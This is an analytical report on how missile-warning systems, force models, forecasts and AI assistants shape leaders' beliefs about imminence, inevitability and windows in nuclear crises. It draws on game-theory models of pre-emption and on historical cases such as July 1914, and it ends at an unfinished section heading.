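# How decision-support and forecasting tools shape leaders' beliefs about timing in nuclear crises

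## Nuclear crisis decisions and the tools that inform them

When two of the nine nuclear-armed states are in a crisis, their leaders have to judge whether an attack is coming, how soon, and how long they can safely wait. They see almost none of the evidence themselves. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, software calculates where the missile will land, staff models estimate how many of a country's own weapons would survive a strike, intelligence agencies write forecasts, and, recently, AI assistants summarise the reports. Much of this is decision support, meaning software that gathers, analyses or presents information, or proposes options, while a person decides. It affects decisions by shaping what that person believes. Beliefs about time deserve separate study because a leader who expects missiles within the hour has a reason to strike first that a leader with a week to decide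 lacks.

### What NC3 does and who decides

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that American NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, from early-warning radars to the aircraft that relay orders to submerged submarines. Sustaining and modernising it will cost about $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

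*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy gives the nuclear command and control system: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting war plans, bringing the president and advisers together to confer, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces. All five have to help ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Designers have to trade these two requirements off against each other, because anything that speeds up an order leaves less chance to catch a mistaken one.

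In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The military adviser most directly involved is the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Admiral Richard Correll has held the post since December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Correll said that before recommending the use of strategic forces he would probably weigh several factors, including the consequences of using them and of not using them. Estimating the consequences of not using them requires some belief about what the adversary will do next, and when.

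Nuclear-armed states differ in who makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the Russian system, like the American one, as a vast Cold War network under a single decision-maker. The prime minister decides in Britain, and the president decides in France. In China, authority lies with the top Communist Party leadership, which acts through the Central Military Commission chaired by Xi Jinping. India's prime minister chairs the Political Council of its Nuclear Command Authority. Pakistan's prime minister heads its National Command Authority, though Saltini and colleagues treat that body's Strategic Plans Division as the working authority on nuclear matters.

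These arrangements affect how a belief about timing takes hold, because where one person decides, only that person has to be convinced. The location of command hubs can also affect it. India and Pakistan keep theirs close to their political centres, and Saltini and colleagues report concern that this creates single points of failure. A leader who could lose the whole chain of command to a few warheads will plausibly feel there is less time to wait.

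In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) distinguishes launch on warning, in which a state fires after its sensors report an attack and before the warheads land, from crises in which leaders have days or weeks to deliberate. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who directed Project Maven, the Pentagon's early programme for analysing drone imagery with AI. The distinction matters here because different tools dominate on the two timescales.

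### Warnings, forecasts and scenarios

Tactical warning is notice, usually minutes before impact, that an attack has been launched. Strategic warning is notice, hours to months ahead, that an adversary may be preparing to attack. It is based on signs of preparation and intent, such as submarines leaving port in unusual numbers, bombers moving to dispersal airfields, or a government sending officials' families abroad.

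Usage varies. Saltini and colleagues, for example, classify the detection of a missile already in flight as "strategic warning". The distinction matters because the two kinds of warning fail in different ways. A second sensor can contradict a false tactical warning within minutes, and if every check fails, the absence of explosions will show that the warning was false. A false strategic warning can persist for months, because troops preparing to defend themselves or to hold an exercise do many of the same things as troops preparing to attack.

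A forecast is a stated probability that an event will happen within a set period, such as a 5 percent chance that a given state will use a nuclear weapon before the end of the year. "War is increasingly likely" includes neither a probability nor a date, so no later event could show it to be wrong, and a minister can read into it whatever urgency others in the room seem to feel.

Exploratory scenarios describe one way events might unfold, without assigning it a probability, so that people can find weak points in their plans. In the spring of 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, gathered more than 60 officials, engineers and civil-society figures in Washington for an exploratory exercise on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Such an exercise can reveal that a procedure breaks down under pressure, but not how often that pressure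 will arise. Problems start when a later briefing repeats a vivid scenario without saying it was hypothetical and presents it as something to expect.

### Three beliefs about time

A belief in imminence is the belief that an attack will come very soon. For example, a prime minister holds this belief if he accepts his intelligence chief's warning that a neighbouring state has fuelled its missiles and will probably fire tonight.

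Leaders see an attack as inevitable when they believe it will come whatever they do. A cabinet might conclude that a rival's leaders have decided on war and that no concession will change their minds, even though none of its members can say in which month the attack will come.

A window is a limited period in which a country can act with advantage, or in which it is exposed. Suppose a general reports that satellites have found most of the adversary's mobile launchers and that the launchers will move at dawn. The window to act against them lasts until then. A country is in the second kind of window if, for example, one of its radars is down for repairs until Friday and it can detect much less in the meantime.

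Leaders can hold one of these beliefs without the others more easily than ordinary speech suggests. When an ultimatum expires at midnight, the attack is imminent but still avoidable, since meeting the demand would stop it. An attack can also look inevitable but years away. Believing this tempts states towards preventive war, which answers a distant threat, while believing an attack is imminent tempts them towards pre-emption, which means striking first because the other side seems about to strike. A window can exist without any hostile plan, so the general with the satellite pictures could make the same report about an adversary who does not intend to attack.

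The same tools can also prevent or reverse each of these beliefs. A leader who sees an estimate that enough submarines would survive any first strike has reason to think waiting is safe. The pressure to act quickly is greatest when all three beliefs favor it, and the arithmetic of striking first shows exactly why.

### Four families of tools

Missile-warning systems use infrared satellites to detect the hot exhaust of a launch, ground radars to track the objects that follow, and other sensors to look for nuclear detonations. In the United States, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system merges these readings. It relies on what the Congressional Research Service calls dual phenomenology, which means drawing on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that the second should not repeat an error peculiar to the first. The system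 assesses whether an attack is under way and, according to Saltini and colleagues, calculates a trajectory, predicted point of impact and time to target for every incoming weapon. The time to target is the most direct indication of imminence that any tool produces. Officers at command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon check the output before it goes to the president.

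Force and tracking models estimate what weapons could do to either side. Some of the input for these models comes from test ranges. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a STRATCOM instruction on how the armed services produce two figures, the reliability of a weapon system and its "circular error probable", the radius within which half of the warheads aimed at a point will fall. Both figures go into the calculation of damage expectancy, the probability that a planned strike achieves the intended damage. Tracking models use imagery, intercepted signals and radar to keep a current list of where the adversary's launchers, ships and command posts are. Together, force and tracking models produce strike options and estimates of what would be damaged and what would survive. These go first to military planners and the STRATCOM commander, and the president then receives a short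 set of options. The models are a natural source of beliefs about windows of opportunity or vulnerability because they compare what a state can destroy or lose now with what it could destroy or lose later.

Forecasts of adversary action draw on intelligence reports, past crises, official statements and observed military movements. Analysts combine these by judgement, by formal scoring or with statistical software. The KGB built a computer model of this type during the Cold War to estimate the risk of an American first strike. A forecast may be a probability, an index or a coloured warning level, and it reaches heads of intelligence agencies first and then ministers and presidents through their regular briefings. Forecasts can strengthen all three beliefs, but they most strengthen the belief in inevitability, because people who see a series of numbers rising tend to expect it to keep rising.

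The newest tools are assistants that run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text. A staff officer supplies a question and a stack of documents, and gets back a summary, an answer or a list of possible courses of action. The first readers are usually analysts and planners several steps below the person who decides, and the text then moves up the chain in other people's documents. Shanahan warns that the outputs may shape wider assessments that feed into nuclear planning, "sometimes without explicit attribution". A summary can mislead even if it contains no invented facts. If ten reports describe forces that may be preparing for either an exercise or an attack, and a two-line summary mentions only the attack, its reader can't tell that the reports were uncertain.

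### AI in and around NC3 as of late 2026

Whether AI is already part of NC3 depends largely on what one counts as AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) treats automation and AI together as integral to nuclear operations for decades. In that broad sense, AI is already part of NC3. According to Saltini and colleagues, American forces already use software that characterises threats from raw sensor data, tracks the readiness of the nuclear forces, displays options and their consequences, and composes launch messages once a human has decided. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls today's early-warning systems semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track while human operators interpret.

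Specialists disagree about nuclear states' use of modern machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. Saltini and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that integration of cutting-edge AI was very probably under way. Two months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal decision procedures.

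Neither statement fits the record well. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use" AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the passage Hays reproduces, Cotton also saw opportunities for adopting the technology in "the nuclear systems architecture". Shanahan's sentence is too strong on intentions, since Cotton stated one. But Cotton was describing future use, and he added that the command needed data scientists and advanced computing platforms to get the full benefit.

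The claim that AI is already being integrated into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) rests mostly on inference. Saltini and colleagues point to agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic test their models with the US nuclear weapons laboratories, but those laboratories design and maintain warheads rather than running the warning network or advising the president in a crisis. Saltini and colleagues also expect the next version of a Navy data link to include AI, though its maker, BAE Systems, does not mention AI in describing it. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, by contrast, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, while work continues on such things as the cybersecurity of NC3.

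Some missile-warning and missile-defence tools are still in development or have only been announced. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In November 2026, Agahi still described the benefit in conditional terms. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports two partnerships to bring AI into missile defence, one between Northrop Grumman and the AI firm Camgian and the other between BAE and Scale AI. These announcements are evidence that the companies expect a market, but they do not show that the technology works.

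The most detailed public plan is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants software to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data should appear on the display within five seconds, preferably two. The software should attach a confidence score to each alert and uncover "predictive threat behaviors", so it would forecast threats as well as warn of them. It should serve human analysts and feed "automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". The request does not mention nuclear weapons, but some American warning radars serve both missile defence and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so a tool bought for missile defence could affect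 the information used for NC3.

GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* summarises a speech in which STRATCOM's commander, Correll, said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, giving intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. He said it can also supply decision-support and wargaming tools at the strategic level, but that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that officers at a 2025 Air Force symposium talked of faster decisions and more secure delivery of orders, always with humans supervising. Correll's argument for early flags is a strong one, since a leader with more notice is under less pressure, but the earlier a flag is raised, the weaker the evidence behind it tends to be.

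The US military already uses AI outside NC3. The Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, has nearly 2 million users, according to GovCIO Media. Scharre and Depp note that American forces used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the recent operations against Iran. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built on software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, Daniel Boguslaw argues from contracting records and commanders' statements that AI is entering "left of launch" work, meaning efforts to predict an enemy missile launch and stop it before it happens. If he is right, AI will affect judgments about both imminence and windows, because the same system would estimate when a launch is coming and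 identify what to hit first. His argument is a journalist's interpretation of scattered documents, and no official account has confirmed it so far.

There is far less public evidence about Russia and China. Saltini and colleagues observe that China has a simpler NC3 system with no Cold War hardware to retrofit, which would let it install modern technology quickly, but this does not show whether it has done so. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the pledge does not cover warning and decision-support software. Russia's older automation is better documented. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system built to get launch orders to the missile forces even if a strike had killed the country's leaders. Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm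 International Peace Research Institute covered Russia's military AI plans in their 2020 study *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. It is harder to establish from outside whether Russian warning or decision-support systems now use modern machine learning. Shanahan's remark that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3 applies to Russia too, but it deserves little weight there because Moscow guards the subject so closely.

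Secrecy also limits what outsiders can claim about the American system. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that significant parts of NC3 are classified and that they inferred some functions from open literature. Outsiders cannot inspect the software that now merges the warning feeds, or tell whether a machine first wrote a sentence in a president's intelligence briefing. Shanahan suspects that the decision-makers may not know either, and wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

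## Why beliefs about timing can lead to a first strike

Two governments that both want peace can still go to war if each becomes convinced that the other is about to attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for the RAND Corporation, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether this could happen to people who reason well or only to people who panic. Most later theories of crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first, start from this paper.

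### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), Schelling describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left. Either may still shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Schelling built a game to test whether such fears feed on each other until a small risk of attack becomes a large one. Each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. Each also has some chance, known to both, of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or a mistake. If that chance is 20 percent on each side, both choose to hold back. The risk lowers the expected value of holding back to 0.64, but it gives neither side a reason to attack. If the chance is 80 percent on each side,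 both choose to attack. If only one side is at 80 percent, the other attacks to protect itself, and the erratic side expects this and attacks too. The tipping point in this example is 50 percent, and when both sides are below it, fear of the other side's fear doesn't add to the risk of attack.

O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, calls this the first significant game model in the field. He also found that other authors did not take it up for many years and that nuclear strategists hardly used game theory, so there is little reason to think that war rooms solve these equations. The equations are useful for checking whether an argument for striking first is logically consistent.

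Schelling found two ways that a spiral of mutual fear could still arise. In the first, a householder facing a burglar becomes more likely to shoot as he gets more frightened. If the burglar notices and becomes more frightened himself, the chance of a shot rises even though neither man decides to shoot. In the second, an imperfect warning system has the same effect on people who don't panic. The system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, its designers can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of an attack will accept weaker evidence before it launches. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival reason to accept weaker evidence too.

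Schelling therefore argued that a state may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### When striking looks cheaper than waiting

A simpler calculation keeps the core of Schelling's condition. Suppose a country loses F if it strikes first, because the enemy retaliates with its surviving weapons. If the enemy strikes first, the country loses S, which is larger, because the enemy fires at full strength and destroys some of the country's weapons before it can use them. It loses 0 if neither side attacks. Let p be the chance that the other side will attack.

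Striking brings a loss of F whatever the other side was planning. Waiting brings a loss of S if the attack comes and none if it doesn't, so its expected loss is p × S, where p is the probability of attack. Striking therefore has the smaller expected loss only when p is greater than F/S.

With F = 80 and S = 100, the threshold is 80 percent. Schelling expressed the same condition as a comparison of two mistakes. Attacking an enemy who would have stayed at peace causes a loss of 80, while holding back from an enemy who does attack adds a loss of 20, the difference between 100 and 80. The first loss is four times as large, so an enemy attack must be at least four times as likely as peace before striking makes sense.

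If the enemy keeps much of its force on submarines that nobody can find, a first strike prevents very little of the damage. F might then be 95, which raises the threshold to 95 percent. A leader would have to be almost certain of an attack before a first strike could look like the lesser evil. A leader who believes the enemy will attack no matter what has that near certainty, and so may see striking first as the lesser evil.

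In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, RAND analyst Davis (1989) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He wrote short, plausible stories that ended in a nuclear first strike, compared them with research on errors of judgement, and classified the reasoning behind the decision to strike. He identified three "dangerous ideas": that total war is inevitable and imminent, that the enemy will almost certainly strike first if we don't, and that striking second would be far worse than striking first. The first two raise p, and the third lowers the threshold. Warnings and forecasts therefore mainly affect p, while force models affect F and S.

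Most of the paths to a first strike that Davis traced involved desperation and fatalism, with little calculation. They came from imagined scenarios, so they can't show how often real leaders would think this way, but they do suggest that a leader could cross the threshold for striking first without ever having worked out where it was.

### What an hour of waiting is worth

The calculation so far offers a choice between striking now and never striking first. Real leaders can usually wait a while and look again.

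Suppose a leader is 90 percent sure that an attack is coming, with F = 80 and S = 100. Under the simple rule, this leader should strike, since 90 is more than 80. But suppose that waiting an hour would reveal whether an attack is coming, perhaps because a satellite will pass over the enemy's missile fields. Let q be the chance that an attack, if one is coming, lands within that hour.

There is a 10 percent chance that no attack is coming, in which case a leader who waits learns this and loses nothing. There is a 90 percent chance that one is coming. The leader then either learns the truth too late, with probability q, and suffers the full loss of 100, or learns it in time to strike first, with a loss of 80. The average loss from waiting is 0.9 × (100q + 80(1 − q)), or 72 + 18q. Striking now brings a loss of 80, so waiting is better unless q exceeds about 44 percent.

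So a leader who is 90 percent sure of being attacked should still wait, unless the attack is likely to arrive very soon. This table gives the highest value of q at which waiting the hour is still the better choice. That value falls quickly as the leader becomes more confident of an attack.

| Leader's confidence that an attack is coming | If striking first costs 80 | If striking first costs 95 |
|---|---|---|
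| 85% | 71% | Waiting always pays |
| 90% | 44% | Waiting always pays |
| 95% | 21% | Waiting is never worse |
| 99% | 4% | 19% |

When p is 100 percent, waiting is never worthwhile, because there is nothing left to learn. A belief in imminence raises q, which makes the hour more dangerous, and a belief in inevitability raises p, which makes the hour less informative, so together they weaken the case for waiting.

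When a window is closing, F, the loss from striking first, grows with delay. Suppose the enemy's mobile launchers are about to disperse, so that F will be 90 an hour from now instead of 80. The loss from waiting is then 81 + 9q, which is more than 80 even when q is zero, so a leader who felt entirely safe for the next hour would still do slightly better by striking at once. A tracking tool that reports that the targets are about to move can therefore create pressure to strike without any new sign of hostile intent.

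Survivable forces reduce the incentive to strike first, because a country that has them loses less if it is struck while it waits. In a 1960 magazine article, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called for strategic forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" whenever warning lights flash.

### Relaxing the assumptions

These calculations all assume a leader who weighs losses by their probabilities. Davis expected people in a crisis to give extra weight to the worst case or, if desperate, to seize on the best case. A leader who compares only the worst outcomes sees a loss of 100 from waiting and 80 from striking, and so strikes however unlikely an attack may be. In this model, the low probability of an attack gives leaders much of their reason to wait, and advice that dwells on the worst case removes it.

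A ruler may also lose something from peace. One who expects to lose power if they back down might rate the loss from peace at 50, which would lower the threshold for striking first from 80 to 60 percent.

The hour of waiting was worth so much partly because it was certain to settle the question. Extra time helps a leader only if somebody can use it to check the evidence. If q is 20 percent, waiting an hour that reveals the truth has an expected loss of 75.6, which is lower than the loss from striking immediately. If the hour reveals nothing and the leader strikes anyway, the expected loss is 83.6, which is higher. If the hour has an even chance of settling the question, the expected loss is 79.6, and waiting is only slightly better than striking immediately.

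The formula also assumes that a country must either strike first or absorb an attack. Under launch on warning, a country instead fires after it detects an attack but before the incoming weapons land. If this works, it reduces what the country loses by waiting if an attack does come. But it also allows a false alarm to start a war, and the formula leaves out that risk.

### Stability despite a first-strike advantage

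The formula treats p as given, but the political scientist Robert Powell asked what happens when p has to be derived from the other side's reasoning. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, accepted the usual premise that even a successful first strike would bring terrible retaliation but might still seem the least bad option if war looked likely enough. He then constructed games in which striking first brings an advantage but nobody ever does it. He concluded that the standard argument focuses too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are only one of several factors that must combine to make a crisis unstable.

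In a book chapter, *Stability and the lack of control* (online 2009), Powell extended the result to more than two nuclear powers. He used the term "threshold of inevitability" for the level of certainty a state needs before a first strike is justified. With M powers, a crisis in his class of games is completely stable if this threshold is above (M − 1)/M. This cutoff is one half for two powers, two thirds for three, and about 89 percent for nine.

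With two powers, a bound like this could arise because only one of them can strike first, so the chance that A goes first and the chance that B goes first cannot add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose each would strike only if it thought the other was more than 50 percent likely to go first. If both judge the odds correctly, they cannot both hold that belief. At least one will therefore never strike, which leaves the other with no attack to pre-empt.

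The 80 percent threshold in the earlier example easily meets Powell's condition for two powers, but not for five or more. Failing to meet it doesn't make war likely, because the condition is enough to guarantee stability but may not be necessary for it. The weaker part of the argument is its requirement that both sides judge the odds correctly. If software in each capital estimates a 90 percent chance of an enemy attack, both governments can be past the threshold at once, even though the two estimates cannot both be right.

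In his later *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), Powell identifies a different danger, that events slip out of control before either state gives way. He describes a nuclear crisis as a contest in which each state repeatedly chooses between quitting and holding on a little longer at greater risk, though neither would deliberately start a nuclear war. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a more recent formal model, uses a similar setting. The disputed asset isn't worth a deliberate nuclear strike to either state, but a conventional fight over it could still become nuclear.

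Being able to back down changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose a concession means a loss of 10 but would cut the chance of attack from 90 to 20 percent. The expected loss from conceding is then 30, far less than the 80 from striking. A leader who thinks that the attack is coming regardless expects the same concession only to add 10 to an expected loss of 90. Besides raising p, a belief in inevitability therefore makes diplomacy look useless.

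Formal models give different results about how stable crises are because small changes in their design can alter the outcome. Bracken and Shubik (1993), in *Crisis stability games*, solved two enlarged versions of an escalation model and found that changing the order of moves or the values placed on the outcomes could switch the solution from restraint to pre-emption. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) addresses this kind of variety by sorting crises according to how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control escalation. Beliefs about timing should matter most where the incentives are strong and control is weak, which the article calls the "firestorm" model.

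### Do closing windows cause wars?

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera has made the fullest case that windows of opportunity and vulnerability are dangerous. He argues that both tempt a declining state to fight now instead of later. This is usually the logic of preventive war, but a window that closes within days can add to the pressure to pre-empt.

Japan in 1941 is one of his test cases. The United States, Britain and the Dutch had cut off its oil, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American naval strength that winter to about 30 percent by 1944. Japan attacked in December. Davis treats the same decision as a classic case of nonrational judgement. The two readings are compatible because Japan's chances really were getting worse, but they were not good even in 1941.

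Another of Van Evera's cases, the United States between 1950 and 1954, ended without a first strike. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and was building up its arsenal, so American superiority was visibly running out. Some officers and officials argued for attacking first, but Eisenhower's government rejected preventive war as a policy in 1954.

Richard Ned Lebow, in his 1984 article *Windows of Opportunity*, argued that restraint of this kind is the normal outcome. He was writing during the American debate over a "window of vulnerability" to Soviet missiles. His best evidence is Germany in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. France could have expected little help from its ally Russia, and Germany could hardly have had a better moment to attack. But Germany did not go to war until 1914, when Russia had largely recovered. Lebow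 concluded that leaders go to war mainly for political reasons, and seldom just because the military balance favours them.

Leaders of nuclear-armed states have also talked in terms of windows. In 1994 William Perry, the American defence secretary, weighed air strikes on North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon. Military Strategy Magazine quotes his warning that the dangers of attacking would be "compounded two to three years from now", once North Korea was producing bombs in quantity. The United States didn't attack. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June, and by October the two governments had signed an agreement to freeze the site.

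Lebow is more convincing than Van Evera about how often windows lead to war. A weaker version of Van Evera's claim still holds, and the arithmetic also supports it. A closing window adds much more urgency for leaders who already expect a war than for those who don't.

### How rare pre-emptive wars are

Mutual fear of attack appears to have rarely been the main cause of war. In his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three that broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon: World War I, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

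The 1967 war fits the theory best. Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai desert, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground within hours. Whoever struck first would gain an enormous advantage, so the threshold for striking was low. Even so, Israel's cabinet waited two weeks while it sounded out Washington.

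China's decision to enter the Korean War is less clear-cut. Mao sent troops in October 1950 as American-led forces advanced towards the Chinese border, and historians still disagree about how much he feared an invasion and how much he wanted a victory for the revolution.

Reiter attributes the small number mainly to the political damage of striking first. On the morning of October 6, 1973, for example, Israeli intelligence expected Egypt and Syria to attack that day, and the chief of staff asked for permission to bomb first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it looked like the aggressor. The attack came that afternoon. In the model, p was close to 1, but the loss of American help would have made F so high that waiting was still better.

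Reiter's count is consistent with the arithmetic, which predicts that pre-emption should be rare wherever F is close to S. But it is evidence against the idea that states usually strike first when they fear an attack. The rate per crisis must be even lower, because Reiter counted wars and left out the crises in which leaders feared an attack but did not strike.

His finding is harder to apply to nuclear crises. None of the three wars involved two nuclear-armed states, and the leaders in all three had days or weeks to think, whereas a missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour. A low rate is also less comforting when a single failure would be catastrophic. Davis warned that a small risk run many times may amount to a large one. If each crisis carried a 1 percent chance of a first strike, the chance of at least one strike across 50 crises would be about 39 percent.

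### July 1914

World War I is the most influential case in this debate. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), James Fearon treats it as the main test of the theory that wars are more likely when attacking is easier than defending. He notes that Van Evera's own check of the theory against other periods was "back-of-the-envelope".

A. J. P. Taylor's 1969 book *War by Timetable* popularised the idea that railway timetables drove the crisis of July 1914. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could bring its full army to bear, so each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not respond left Germany less time to do so. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days, so Germany could not mobilise and then wait, as other countries could. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany sent an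 ultimatum with a twelve-hour limit the next day and declared war on 1 August. That day the Kaiser, who briefly hoped that France would stay out, wanted to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* that the most dangerous quality armed forces can have is a premium on haste, meaning an advantage for the side that moves first. Van Evera added that this advantage was largely an illusion in 1914, since machine guns and trenches favoured the defender, but that leaders acted as if it were real.

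The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputed the timetable account in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, published in the winter of 1990–91. He argued that the leaders understood that mobilisation would mean war and chose it deliberately. Several of their decisions support his argument. The tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July and cancelled it the same evening after a telegram from the Kaiser. Germany's chancellor held back German mobilisation so that Russia would move first and take the blame. The French government ordered its troops to stay ten kilometres behind the frontier for much the same reason. All three accepted military delays for a political purpose, which they could hardly have done if the timetables had determined their decisions.

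Other historians, following Fritz Fischer, put more weight on a closing window of opportunity. In the spring of 1914, Moltke told the German foreign secretary that Russia would complete its rearmament in two or three years, and that Germany should fight before then. On this reading, Germany's leaders wanted a preventive war, or were at least willing to risk one, and rushed at the end of July mostly to carry it out.

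The evidence best supports the view that the timetables made delay dangerous for leaders who had already decided that war was coming, but did little to bring them to that decision. On 30 July, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, won over the tsar by arguing that war could no longer be avoided and that Russia had better be ready for it. Russia needed weeks longer than Germany to assemble its army, so once the tsar accepted that war was unavoidable, he had little reason to wait another day.

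## Missile warning and the minutes before a decision

A president facing a missile attack would have minutes to decide, far less than the night the tsar had to reconsider his mobilisation order in July 1914. Missiles from the far side of the planet reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines closer in can arrive in 15, according to Bruce Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018). Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s and later studied nuclear command at Princeton.

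### From launch to order

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) described the American response to a Russian launch minute by minute. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, assesses the first data along with U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), whose commander also briefs the president on options. Blair's timings are estimates by a well-informed outsider.

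| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's exhaust and alerts the command centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander describes the threat and the options, and recommends one |
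| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–27 | Crews check the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president hears the options before the ground radars have detected anything, so the briefing relies on infrared satellites alone. If the radars detect nothing until minute 15, he has about two minutes to consider both kinds of evidence. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, similarly estimates that he would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. Blair's own estimate for some high-threat situations is a briefing of as little as 30 seconds, followed by six minutes or less to decide.

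Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents, the call to bring in advisers often failed to reach them in time. Sometimes only STRATCOM's commander joined, so nobody else was available to question the response the commander had just recommended.

### The deadline that launch on warning sets

The United States keeps up to 400 missiles in fixed silos. To fire them before Russian warheads arrive, the president has to give the order by about minute 17. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, names three requirements for launch on warning: early detection, a quick presidential decision and rapid launch by the crews. A delay in detection therefore leaves the president less time to decide.

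In a real attack, the warheads would start to explode at minute 27. Explosions, or their absence, would settle whether the alarm was true, but about ten minutes too late to order the silo missiles launched. A president willing to lose those missiles if the attack was real could wait for that proof, because submarines at sea would survive and can wait months for instructions.

Missiles from nearby submarines leave almost no time to decide. In Blair's sequence, about ten minutes pass between the order and the last silo launch. If a warhead could reach the silos at minute 15, the order would have to go out by minute 5, one minute after the first confidence report.

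General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that the procedures pushed presidents "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair, who quotes him, calls this "jamming" the president. Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still included jamming, even though President Obama had told the Pentagon to find more time for the decision.

Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) studied the problem for Congress in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* and advised keeping the ability to fire promptly. They accept that a short deadline raises the risk of miscalculation, but they think an enemy who expects a prompt response is less likely to attack. They also point out that a president can always decline to fire and keep gathering information. The president does have that authority, but Butler was describing how the choice would look during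 the briefing, and his experience counts for more on that point.

Early American plans allowed for firing even sooner. According to the National Security Archive (2019), commanders wanted the option of striking first if they received strategic warning of a Soviet attack. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the nuclear war plan that President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included that option.

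### Why the same alarm can mean different things

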